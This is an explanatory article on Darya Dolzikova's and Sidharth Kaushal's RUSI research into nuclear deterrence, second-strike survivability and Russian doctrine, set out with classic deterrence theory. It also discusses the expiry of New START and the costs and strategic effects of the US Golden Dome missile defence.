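# Darya Dolzikova on emerging technology, nuclear escalation and strategic stability

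## Who Dolzikova is, and how technology can weaken nuclear deterrence

Darya Dolzikova is a Senior Research Fellow in nuclear policy at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. Her RUSI profile, *Darya Dolzikova*, lists Iran's nuclear programme and military threats to nuclear facilities as her particular expertise. Her European Leadership Network profile, also titled *Darya Dolzikova*, adds Russian nuclear thinking and the role of Britain's nuclear force in European security. Two of her papers are most relevant here. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* (Kaushal and Dolzikova, 2025), which RUSI published in August 2025, examines how Moscow came to fear for its ability to retaliate. Its lead author is Sidharth Kaushal, RUSI's specialist in sea power, and the title page credits the paper to him "with" Dolzikova, so its claims are joint.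 *Nuclear Deterrence in Shifting Euro-Atlantic Security Architecture*, which she wrote alone and published in January 2026, examines how Europe can deter Russia while American support is in doubt. Both papers deal mainly with missiles, defences and doctrine, and neither focuses on artificial intelligence.

### What a second strike has to survive

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to answer a nuclear attack in kind. The threat is credible only if the attacked country would still have nuclear weapons and be able to fire them. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive an enemy's first attack. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build more weapons. If a country might lose its ability to launch a second strike, its enemy has a reason to attack, and the country itself has a reason to use its weapons before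 they are destroyed.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued against the belief, held by many people in the 1950s, that a few hydrogen bombs were enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed, without saying so, that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, he wrote, a bomber's chance of surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million.

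Wohlstetter set out six hurdles for any retaliating force. It must operate in peacetime at an affordable cost and without accidents. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the decision to the crews. The weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters or evacuation. The enemy can focus on whichever hurdle the force seems least able to clear. Better surveillance and more accurate missiles make it harder for the force to survive, and missile defence makes it harder for its weapons to get through. Cyber operations could, in principle, stop the order to fire from reaching the crews by disrupting nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and communications used to warn, order and restrain nuclear forces.

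Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command, meant to limit or prevent retaliation. Kaushal and Dolzikova define a credible counterforce capability as one that leaves the opponent unable to inflict unacceptable damage with certainty, even if some of its weapons survive. That is a much lower standard than total disarmament, which is why a large arsenal does not by itself free a state from worry about such an attack.

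Planners long assumed that only nuclear weapons could do this. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 scholarly roundtable, describes a newer concern. A country that uses only conventional missiles or cyber operations to damage its rival's nuclear forces might expect the rival to hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons. The more plausible that expectation becomes, the less certain retaliation looks.

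### How much damage counts as unacceptable

Assured retaliation means certainty that a country's surviving forces could inflict unacceptable damage. This is a higher standard than minimum deterrence, in which a country trusts that the prospect of any nuclear retaliation will deter an enemy. Planners have wanted to quantify unacceptable damage. Kaushal and Dolzikova report that the United States during the Cold War set the threshold at 400 warheads delivered on the Soviet homeland, and that Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense, reduced it to 200. They take the figures from a 2013 Russian article and call Russian definitions "roughly analogous".

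Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, also used the figure of 400 in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that 400 American weapons, averaging more than a megaton each, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert at the time carried more than 2,200 such weapons, over five times as many as McNamara thought had to reach their targets.

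The Pentagon's estimates, which the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period summarises, help explain why 200 warheads could later seem enough. Officials had settled on a standard of being able to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. By their calculations, 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent, and destroy 59 per cent of industrial capacity. With 200, the shares rose to 21 and 72 per cent, which met the standard. Each further warhead added less than the one before.

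The standard of 200 was a judgement by the Secretary of Defense that the president and Congress accepted, and a count of warheads means little without their explosive power. Brown came to doubt that a threat to cities was enough. The January 1979 news agency report *Threat of obliteration 'no longer adequate'* described him telling Congress that the United States was adding Soviet missile silos and other military targets to its plans. The thresholds are best read as evidence that planners started with the number of warheads that would arrive and worked backwards.

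### How small losses compound

The numbers in this example are invented. A country owns 1,000 warheads. It expects 40 per cent to survive a first strike and the enemy's defences to stop half of those it then fires. So 400 survive and 200 arrive, which is exactly the lower American threshold. Then the enemy gets better at tracking mobile launchers and submarines, which cuts survival to 30 per cent, and builds better interceptors, which stop 60 per cent of the warheads fired.

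| Invented case | Survive the first strike | Get past defences | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Better tracking only | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Better defences only | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Both | 300 | 40% | 120 |

Each improvement looks modest. Better tracking lowers survival by ten percentage points, and better defences lower penetration by the same amount. Together they remove 40 per cent of the retaliation, because each applies to whatever the other has left. If the country had set its threshold at 130 arrivals, it would have stayed above it after either change alone, but not after both. To get back to 200 arrivals at the reduced rates, it would need about 330 extra warheads to offset the tracking alone, 250 to offset the defences alone, and roughly 670 to offset both, which is more than the two separate figures combined.

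The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to found the modern theory of deterrence, applied the same kind of arithmetic to arms control. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he started from the number of missiles a country would want left after an enemy's first strike and asked what that implied for a treaty limit on missiles. He noted that concern about surprise attack could reverse the usual disarmament case for a low limit, because a low limit leaves an attacker fewer missiles to find and hit.

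The example treats the percentages as known, but in practice nobody knows them. In a study of American counterforce weapons, Leitenberg (2026) stresses the technical and tactical uncertainties that hinder a large disarming strike, and points out that they weighed on Soviet planners as well as American ones. Wohlstetter had already warned against concluding that uncertainty alone will deter. The attacker chooses the day, can study the defender's weak points beforehand, and may know far more about his own missiles than the defender does. "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his," Wohlstetter wrote. Both points seem right. Counterforce is hard to carry out, but a defender cannot safely assume that the other side finds it as hard as it looks from outside.

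### Why doubt can bring the first shot forward

A country that doubts its second strike can disperse its launchers and raise their alert level. It can adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. It can let commanders in the field fire without an order from the capital, in case the capital is cut off. Or it can plan for pre-emption, striking first if it believes an enemy attack is imminent. The roundtable introduction lists most of these as likely reactions to new threats against nuclear forces, and as steps that could further reduce stability.

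The invented arsenal shows why a country might be drawn to launch on warning. If it fired all 1,000 warheads before the attack landed, 500 would arrive at the starting rates, compared with 200 if it waited. After both improvements, 400 would arrive, compared with 120. Firing early would then deliver more than three times as many warheads as waiting, up from two and a half times. The increase comes entirely from the fall in survival, because the defences stop the same share of warheads whether they are fired early or late.

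But the country then depends on its alarms. The introduction retells an example from the political scientist Scott Sagan's research. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alert at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases in the region, and Volk airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Forces that can survive an attack leave time to correct a false alarm.

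Kaushal and Dolzikova find that, as expected, nuclear states that fear a first strike tend towards launch on warning, while more secure ones tend to wait for the attack itself or to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Kaushal, writing alone in *Russia's Nuclear Deterrent and Its Weapons Procurement* (October 2026), expects Russia to rely more on early strikes and prompt response, and to give mobile launchers and submarines a smaller role, mainly in retaliation.

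A state may fit warheads to its missiles as a precaution or as a signal meant to stay limited, but its opponent sees a step that a country would also take before attacking. Kaushal and Dolzikova argue that when a state lacks assured retaliation, even a limited step like this raises the risk of a first strike against it. An opponent that thinks it could disarm the state now, but might not be able to once the weapons have dispersed, has a reason to strike quickly. It may also be reluctant to start with a limited strike, because that would give away surprise. Kaushal and Dolzikova note that the US Strategic Air Command opposed plans for limited strikes in the 1970s for this reason, when it believed, perhaps wrongly, that a successful first strike was almost within its reach.

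The best-known example of this predicament is Schelling's. A householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether such fears really reinforce each other when both sides calculate rationally.

His model, which Schelling reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives mutual restraint a value of 1 and simultaneous attack a value of 0. Striking an opponent who holds back is worth *h*, and holding back while the opponent strikes is worth −*h*. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, for example through irrationality or by mistake. My expected payoff is (1 − *P*) − *Ph* if I wait and (1 − *P*)*h* if I attack, so waiting is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*.

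Below the limit, each side sees that the other has no good reason to shoot, so the fear of each other's fear adds nothing to the danger. If the risk from either side passes the limit, both attack. This result surprised those who expected a gradual spiral. Technology matters because it can change *h*, and the limit moves with *h*. With *h* at 0.5, a country can tolerate any risk of unprovoked attack below 50 percent. If better counterforce raises *h* to 0.8, it can tolerate only a 20 percent risk, and a suspicion that used to be harmless becomes a reason to fire. Schelling also allowed that people may shoot from nervousness instead of calculation. Each side's fright can then feed the other's, and the reassuring part of the result no longer holds.

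A country can therefore gain by making its rival feel safer. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. In the same way, a country might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or from reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack in ways the enemy can see.

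All of these calculations depend on beliefs. McNamara insisted that an aggressor must believe in the American capacity to retaliate, and also that American planners should assume the "worst plausible case" about the enemy. In the invented arsenal, if the enemy's new tracking system does not work, 40 per cent of the warheads would still survive. The country cannot know that, so under McNamara's second rule it plans on 30 per cent and moves to launch on warning. Its second strike is as strong as before, but it now risks launching on a false alarm. An attacker can make the opposite mistake by trusting a tracking system that would fail, and discover the failure only when the other side retaliates.

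Governments differ considerably in how much doubt they will tolerate. China has maintained a retaliatory posture for decades with far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia, assuming that the mere possibility of a second strike is enough to deter, though Kaushal and Dolzikova add that this may be changing. Russian planners have sought much more certainty.

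## Why precision weapons made Russia fear for its ability to retaliate

Russia uses its nuclear weapons to deter an all-out American attack. Since the 1990s, it has also sought to make up for NATO's stronger conventional forces by threatening limited nuclear use in a European war. Kaushal and Dolzikova argue that this second role depends on the first. From about 2017, in their account, Russian planners became much more afraid of losing their ability to retaliate, and their response left less room for limited use.

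### Why limited use needs assured retaliation

After the Soviet Union broke up, Moscow dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It began developing new low-yield weapons to add to its substrategic nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited or regional use rather than an all-out exchange. By 2010 Russian doctrine described damage that an enemy would find "subjectively unacceptable" because it outweighed what the enemy hoped to gain, even though it fell far short of destroying the enemy's society. Analysts call this "dosing". The escalation ladder that Kaushal and Dolzikova reproduce starts with conventional missile strikes in a local war, moves to single or grouped nuclear strikes in a regional war, and ends with mass nuclear use.

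If Russia fired one substrategic warhead at a NATO airbase and its ability to retaliate was assured, trying to disarm it would be suicidal for the United States, and both sides would have a reason to keep the exchange small. Without that assurance, even one small strike would invite a disarming attack. In a 2019 article, Major General Andrei Sterlin, a senior General Staff planner, and two colleagues called strategic stability a "substructure" on which coercion at lower levels depends.

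### How separate weapons came to look like one plan

Russian officers had worried about a disarming strike since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, in 2002 (the RUSI paper gives the year as 2004). Kaushal and Dolzikova accept that conventional missiles alone could not destroy much of Russia's arsenal. But a conventional missile that destroys a radar or a command post frees a nuclear warhead for another target, so an attacker can hit more targets with the same number of warheads. In the attack that Russian officers describe, conventional missiles first blind radars and disrupt command. Submarine-launched nuclear warheads then destroy silos, surveillance helps to find the mobile launchers, and missile defences intercept what Russia still fires.

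The W76-1, an American submarine-launched warhead, has a new fuze. Late in the flight, the fuze compares the warhead's measured altitude with the expected one, calculates whether it will land long or short, and adjusts the height of the explosion so that the blast still destroys a silo or bunker. The warhead is no more accurate than before, but it is more likely to destroy its target. American submarines previously had about 400 warheads suited to such targets, the more powerful W88s. The new fuze could add around 800. It would also free W88s for attacks on mobile launchers, where a bigger explosion makes up for not knowing exactly where the launcher is.

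The W76-2 has a yield of about five kilotons and cannot destroy hardened targets. The first Trump administration introduced it so that the United States could answer limited Russian nuclear use with a similarly limited strike. But it flies on the same missile as the W76-1. Russian sensors would detect a few missiles rising from the sea but could not measure the yield of their warheads, and Russia's leaders would have minutes to decide whether a disarming attack had begun. If they held their fire and the strike turned out to be small, they would have shown that they could not really launch on warning.

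Russia's time to react shrank further with the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in 2019. RUSI's *The Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, a 2024 commentary by Kaushal and his colleague Matthew Savill, attributes the withdrawal to Russian violations, chiefly a cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia had often complained about the treaty, but the treaty had kept a class of missile that could reach Moscow out of Europe, while Russian missiles of the same class could not reach Washington from Russian soil.

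Kaushal and Dolzikova say a ballistic missile or a hypersonic glide vehicle would take five minutes to fly from eastern Germany to Moscow. A hypersonic glide vehicle is a manoeuvring warhead that a rocket releases to glide at more than five times the speed of sound. Five minutes looks like a worst case, because Berlin is about 1,600 kilometres from Moscow and the weapon would have to average more than five kilometres a second. At Mach 10, the speed they give for an earlier American test glider, the trip would take eight or nine minutes. That is barely more than the seven minutes that A G Semyonov, a former Russian missile forces commander, considers the absolute minimum in which Russian command could respond. Destroying a command post would not cut off the arsenal permanently, but the slowest backup procedure took 40 minutes in the early 2000s, and even ten minutes could be too long if warheads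 were already falling towards the silos.

Estimates differ on whether conventional missiles can destroy the silos themselves. An older American estimate was that a glide vehicle with a 1,000-kilogram penetrator could go through 40 metres of concrete. Dark Eagle, the hypersonic missile that the Biden administration planned to send to Germany, carries about 225 kilograms. Kaushal and Dolzikova calculate that it would penetrate 15 metres, half the 30 metres they estimate for a typical Russian silo's protection. Russian officials have repeatedly told Americans that such weapons threaten Russia's silos, so they may be relying on the higher estimate.

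Mobile launchers are softer targets because a missile truck has no concrete around it, and a conventional warhead can destroy it if the attacker knows where it is. Russia's adversaries probably know the locations of many of the prepared sites from which strategic missiles launch. In a crisis, Russia would have to choose between dispersing the trucks, which would look like preparation for war, and leaving them in place, where they would be easier to hit.

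### What Moscow announced in 2020

In June 2020 Vladimir Putin signed a statement of nuclear policy. According to *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Bugos, 2020), it was the first time Russia had gathered this policy into one document and published it. CNA's English translation, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), lists four conditions that make nuclear use possible. Two were familiar: an attack with weapons of mass destruction, and conventional aggression that threatens the state's existence. The other two, which directly concerned the second strike, were reliable information that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies, and an attack on sites whose loss could disrupt nuclear retaliation.

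The document did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional missiles. Two months later Sterlin and another General Staff officer, Alexander Khryapin, made this explicit in the army newspaper, writing that "any attacking missile will be perceived as carrying a nuclear warhead" (quoted in Air Force Times, *Russia warns it will see any incoming missile as nuclear*, 2020).

Kaushal and Dolzikova call this "essentially a hair trigger posture" and also a rational one. If Russia cannot distinguish a W76-2 from a W76-1, it can discourage Washington from using either by saying in advance that it won't try to tell them apart. But if Moscow says that one incoming missile may start a nuclear war, it cannot easily claim that a Russian nuclear strike in Europe would stay small.

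The phrase "hair trigger" somewhat overstates the text. The conditions make nuclear use possible, but the president still decides, and Sterlin and Khryapin left the scale of any retaliation to the leadership "depending on the evolving situation".

The 2020 document also promised "unacceptable damage" and dropped the earlier language about damage tailored to the enemy. Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, found this puzzling, because a threat of massive damage in reply to any provocation is hard to believe. Kaushal and Dolzikova explain the change as a result of Russia's fear of counterforce. Sokov saw little else that was new. He took a paragraph about ending a conflict on terms acceptable to Russia to mean that Russia would turn to nuclear weapons if it faced a major defeat, which would mean the document keeps much of the old threat.

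Johnson argues in *Russia's Deceptive Nuclear Policy* that Russia no doubt has secret guidance for using its nuclear weapons and would never publish it. The public text shows what Moscow wanted others to believe, so a phrase missing from it may tell us little about Russia's war plans.

### What the war in Ukraine added

Kaushal and Dolzikova's second argument concerns Russia's ability to hit targets in Europe. They compare what Russian officers expected before 2022 with what happened. In the first days of the invasion, Russia fired six to eight cruise missiles at one Ukrainian airbase and five at another. Konstantin Sivkov, formerly of the General Staff, had estimated that a large war would require about 18 missiles per airbase, even allowing for air defences, and at least 500 to slow down NATO's air forces as a whole.

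Ukraine's air force survived, and the country's armed forces claim to shoot down about 67 per cent of the cruise missiles of Russia's main types. If NATO intercepted the same share, Kaushal and Dolzikova reckon, Russia would need about three times as many missiles. That would raise Sivkov's estimate from 500 to about 1,500, more than the roughly 1,300 cruise missiles that Russia's navy and air force had in 2020. Tripling may overstate the problem, since his estimate for each base already allowed for some interceptions, and Russia has since increased production. Still, the harder the job is with conventional missiles, the more tempted Russia would be to use nuclear ones.

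Interception also makes it hard to keep a nuclear strike small. If the claimed interception rate of 67 per cent is right and each missile's fate is independent of the others, Russia would have to fire six missiles to be 90 per cent sure that at least one warhead got through. There would then be a 64 per cent chance that two or more arrived. Two missiles would be enough with the faster Kinzhal, for which Ukraine claims an interception rate of 25 per cent. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the missile and on the defences. Kaushal and Dolzikova warn that published interception rates are unreliable, and add that NATO's own coverage is still thin.

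Russia may also lose the ships and aircraft that carry these weapons. The Black Sea Fleet has lost a third of its ships, and Ukraine's allies appear to warn it when Russian strategic bombers prepare to take off. If Moscow expects to lose launchers throughout the conventional phase of a war, it has a reason to use its substrategic weapons early and in large numbers.

All of this is inference about what Russian planners ought to have learned. Kaushal and Dolzikova admit that Russian discussion of the war's nuclear lessons has barely begun, and they describe deducing those lessons as "a fraught process".

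### Russia's hedges

Several of Russia's new weapons make more sense if its leaders doubt their ability to retaliate. Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle carried on silo-based missiles, can manoeuvre past defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-armed torpedo with intercontinental range, and Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine. Poseidon revives an idea from Stalin's time, when Soviet bombers seemed unlikely to survive a war. Soviet planners abandoned the original because ballistic missiles were far more efficient. Kaushal and Dolzikova concede that work on many of these weapons began long before 2017, as insurance after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They give more weight to Moscow's decisions around 2018 to fund them as full programmes and announce them before they were ready.

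Burevestnik has failed several tests. Russia claimed a successful flight of 14,000 kilometres in October 2025, and a successful Poseidon test the same month. Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* says neither weapon is likely to become operational within five years. In The Telegraph's *Putin’s ‘unbeatable’ nuclear-powered missile has several serious drawbacks* (2025), Kaushal says Burevestnik "may be viewed as a bargaining chip". That makes the missile weaker evidence of fear, since a government might build a weapon to trade away without being especially worried about its ability to retaliate.

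Oreshnik is an intermediate-range ballistic missile on a road-mobile launcher. Russia first used it, with a conventional payload, against the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. *Nuclear Arsenal of Russia* records a second strike in January 2026, shortly after a battalion went on duty in Belarus. The missile can get through most European defences, so a small salvo might be enough. A launcher that survives the conventional phase would also give a Russian leader more time to decide. But Oreshnik shares a booster with a Russian intercontinental missile, and the two probably look alike to American satellites at launch. Russia has the same problem with the American W76-2. The risk of confusion helps explain why Moscow warned Washington before the Dnipro strike.

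Russia is close to keeping a Yasen-class cruise-missile submarine near the American coast year-round. The Soviet Union did something similar with ballistic-missile submarines in the 1980s, to give Washington as little warning as American missiles in Europe gave Moscow. Some former American officials think today's patrols are mainly about prestige. Kaushal and Dolzikova disagree, because Russia has only five of these submarines, a permanent patrol would occupy all the available ones, and occasional visits would bring nearly as much prestige. Their argument against the prestige explanation seems persuasive, but it leaves open whether the submarines are there to threaten a first strike or to deter one. The same doubt applies to a 2021 exercise in which three Russian ballistic-missile submarines broke through Arctic ice. Two Russian academics presented it as practice for pre-emption, but a submarine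 hiding under ice is also well placed to retaliate.

Russia has paired a laser called Peresvet with some of its mobile missile units, apparently to dazzle the satellites that might find them. American intelligence suggested in 2024 that Russia was planning to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, although some analysts think the project is a nuclear-powered jammer. Kaushal and Dolzikova would treat such a weapon in orbit as a sign that Moscow believed its options for limited escalation had eroded. They expect Russia to recover its flexibility if it builds enough of its new S-500 interceptors and trusts them to stop submarine-launched missiles.

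### How strong the evidence is

The 2025 paper, funded by US European Command, describes its method as a "hoop test". In political science, this is a condition that a hypothesis must meet to remain plausible, much as a suspect must have been in town on the day of the crime. A suspect who was elsewhere is cleared, but being in town proves little because plenty of other people were there too. Kaushal and Dolzikova also want to show that their explanation is more likely than its rivals, which a hoop test alone cannot do.

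They surveyed a decade of three Russian military journals. In *Military Thought*, references to counterforce attacks that open with conventional missiles increased between 2019 and 2023, most sharply after 2020. They give no yearly counts. The fear is supposed to explain the doctrine, but the sharpest increase came after the doctrine, so some officers may have been following the official line. They also report a rise in related articles from 2017 to 2020, which fits their account better.

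Kaushal and Dolzikova found no Russian source that directly said limited nuclear options had lost credibility. Their best evidence comes from three critics of official policy, who complained that Russia had gone back to a rigid Cold War approach of large-scale retaliation. One of them, Admiral Sergei Avakyants, commanded the Pacific Fleet and until recently had access to classified information. But Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, dismisses the idea that an attacker could disarm Russia. Kaushal and Dolzikova interpret him as confident about the present but worried about where American programmes are heading. They think Russian officers fear that Russia will fall from assured retaliation to minimum deterrence.

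The paper is inconsistent about whether the danger is real. In its main argument, it describes an American counterforce capability that is "perceived (but arguably not real)", but in the final chapter it says that American weapons together "present Russia with a credible counterforce capability". The first claim is safer, and the argument about doctrine depends only on Russia's perception. Sokov calls a conventional disarming strike "far-fetched", but he also thinks Russia's arsenal is not survivable enough to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, which is close to what the Russian officers were saying.

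Russia replaced the 2020 document in November 2024. The new version added a massed air and missile attack to the conditions for nuclear use, and lowered another condition from a threat to the state's existence to a critical threat to its integrity. Kaushal and Dolzikova see the same fear behind the new conditions, which they describe as "possibly still restrictive". Minic (2025) disagrees in *Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, concluding from Russian military sources that Moscow lowered its threshold to rebuild the credibility of its threats after the West kept supporting Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise writes that the revision broadened the range of potential nuclear use. Fear of counterforce explains the clause on massed attack well, but Minic's account better explains the timing and a provision that treats an attack by a non-nuclear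 country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack.

Minic also doubts that Russia ever developed a clear and stable concept of limited nuclear strikes, although he agrees that such strikes became part of its strategy. If he is right, the Russian plans that American missiles could disrupt were less settled than the 2025 paper implies.

### Kaushal's later forecast

The 2025 paper left Russia's direction open, but in his October 2026 paper for RUSI, Kaushal expects Russia to improve its arsenal instead of enlarging it because it is short of money and industrial capacity. It would concentrate on silo-based missiles such as the new Sarmat, on glide vehicles and attacks from several directions, and on anti-satellite lasers and jammers.

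In 2025 he and Dolzikova had called silo missiles ambiguous evidence. Sarmat carries ten warheads, about three times as many as Russia's main mobile missile, so even a few surviving missiles could do great damage. But a silo cannot move, which gives Russia a reason to fire early, and its crew can prepare a launch with few visible signs. An American planner could reasonably see Sarmat as a first-strike weapon. The later forecast leans more towards the offensive interpretation.

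Mobile launchers matter less in this forecast than in the 2025 paper, which described them as a possible way to buy time. Oreshnik could still buy time in a regional war. Kaushal and Dolzikova recall that the Soviet defence minister Andrei Grechko opposed an earlier road-mobile missile, the SS-20, because it suggested that Moscow was willing to absorb a first strike instead of pre-empting one. Kaushal now expects a force closer to what Grechko wanted.

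Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate depends heavily on whether its Sarmat missile works. A test in September 2024 badly damaged the launch site. In RUSI's *Russia’s Sarmat Test Failure*, Kaushal suggested that designers had caused the trouble by shortening the time the engines burn to make the missile harder to intercept, though he stressed that nobody outside Russia knew the cause. If he is right, Russia sacrificed a lot of reliability to get past defences that mostly did not exist yet, which is better evidence of sincere fear than any journal article. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports a successful test on 12 May 2026. Kaushal thinks that if reliability problems persist, Russian leaders may feel they have to disperse their mobile missiles earlier in a crisis.

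## US missile defence, China's rise and Europe's long-range missiles

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to deliver them, according to GB News' *Russia ready for 'new reality' without ANY nuclear arms control limits*. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

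In BBC News' *Fears of new arms race as US-Russia nuclear weapons treaty expires*, Dolzikova called the expiry "concerning, because there are drivers on both sides to expand their strategic capabilities". She said Russia seemed to have "some concerns about their ability to penetrate US air defences". The BBC's reporter linked this worry to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned national missile shield, and listed the new Russian weapons built to get past defences. In The Washington Post's *The treaty limiting U.S. and Russian nuclear arms is expiring* (2026), Dolzikova said that during the Cold War the United States only had to deter Russia and reassure its allies. "Now, we have this additional competitor emerging," she added, evidently meaning China.

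Dolzikova and Kaushal expanded on the argument in RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026), a commentary published the same day. They expected little to change at first. The treaty had never covered the shorter-range nuclear weapons that most threaten Europe, and both the United States and Russia were struggling to replace their old missiles. Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, was 81 per cent over budget. The quickest way to expand either arsenal would be to load stored warheads onto missiles already in service. The European Policy Centre's *The end of New START* is equally cautious about the immediate military effects.

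Trump said he wanted a better treaty than New START. Gottemoeller (2026), who led the American team that negotiated New START, welcomed this in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that within two weeks Washington had proposed talks with several countries at once. But China refuses to join formal negotiations while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 for each of the other two.

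### What Golden Dome would defend against

Earlier American homeland defences were meant to stop a few missiles from North Korea or Iran. Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, described a narrower priority, defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on the leaders who would decide how to respond. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes two stages. The first, due by 2028, would link existing systems to defend against these attacks, and the second would add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035.

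The most disputed component is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. Twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Pentagon would award production contracts only if it judged the idea feasible.

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares cost estimates for Congress, calculated that a system meeting the full executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's figure of $185 billion covers ten years and probably a different design, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its plans. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the larger sum would buy several thousand satellites, about six sites to engage intercontinental missiles, and 35 regional sites against hypersonic and cruise missiles. Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense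 system* quotes the budget office as saying that even this system "would not be an impenetrable shield". Some missiles from a large Russian or Chinese attack would get through.

Golden Dome's immediate problem is money. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) quotes the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, saying in November that her office had committed all of its funding. For 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million through the regular budget and another $17.1 billion through a one-off bill, which the Senate majority leader thinks is unlikely to pass. Senate appropriators want to add $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead, and to get an independent cost estimate. Guetlein warned in August that the programme was at risk if Congress could not agree on how to fund it. Waterman (2026),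 in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, reports a further doubt, that the programme may end when Trump leaves office because it is so closely associated with him.

### Why a leaky shield could still matter

The budget office considered a large Russian or Chinese attack, but Russian planners worry more about what they could launch after an American first strike. In *Golden Dome for America*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Raymond Wang and Lachlan MacKenzie cite a joint Russian and Chinese statement warning that, after such a strike, the defences would have to stop only "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Dolzikova and Kaushal add in their RUSI commentary that the defences might blunt a deliberately limited Russian response to a mostly conventional attack.

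Another invented example shows why it matters whether Russia fires before or after a first strike against it. Suppose the United States has enough interceptors to stop 150 warheads. If Russia fires 1,550 at once, the defences stop fewer than one in ten. If a first strike has left Russia with only 300 to fire, the same defences stop half.

The effect on China would be greater. If 30 per cent of its warheads survive a first strike, China could fire 180 from an arsenal of 600, and 30 would get through. With 1,500, the number American intelligence expects it to have by 2035, it could fire 450, and 300 would get through. Ten times as many warheads would therefore arrive from an arsenal two and a half times as large. China would still have this incentive to build more warheads under Guetlein's narrower priority, because interceptors that can stop a small North Korean attack might also stop a small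 Chinese one.

Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton, a former Pentagon official responsible for homeland defence, think critics overstate the danger. In CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, they point out that China has tripled its arsenal since 2020 and that Russia was already fielding new nuclear weapons. They doubt that either country wants a balance, and expect both to object to any strong American defence. They think better defences might discourage an attack or bring Moscow and Beijing back to negotiations. If Russia and China build weapons to defeat those defences, Swope and Dalton see that as normal military competition, like the spread of tanks after 1916 or the search for ways to detect stealth aircraft.

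Their point about China is good. Wang and MacKenzie also expect Beijing to treat Golden Dome as vindication of a build-up it had already chosen. The point about Russia is weaker, because several of Russia's new weapons began as insurance against American missile defences after 2002. The comparison with tanks and stealth aircraft also leaves out that a country that doubts its second strike has a reason to fire early, whereas a country whose aircraft become easier to detect may lose more of them.

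Russian experts also question whether Golden Dome is technically possible and whether later presidents will pay for it. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia must take it "very seriously", but that he was confident Russian missiles would get through. According to an analysis from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, the project will be little more than a research programme for the next few years.

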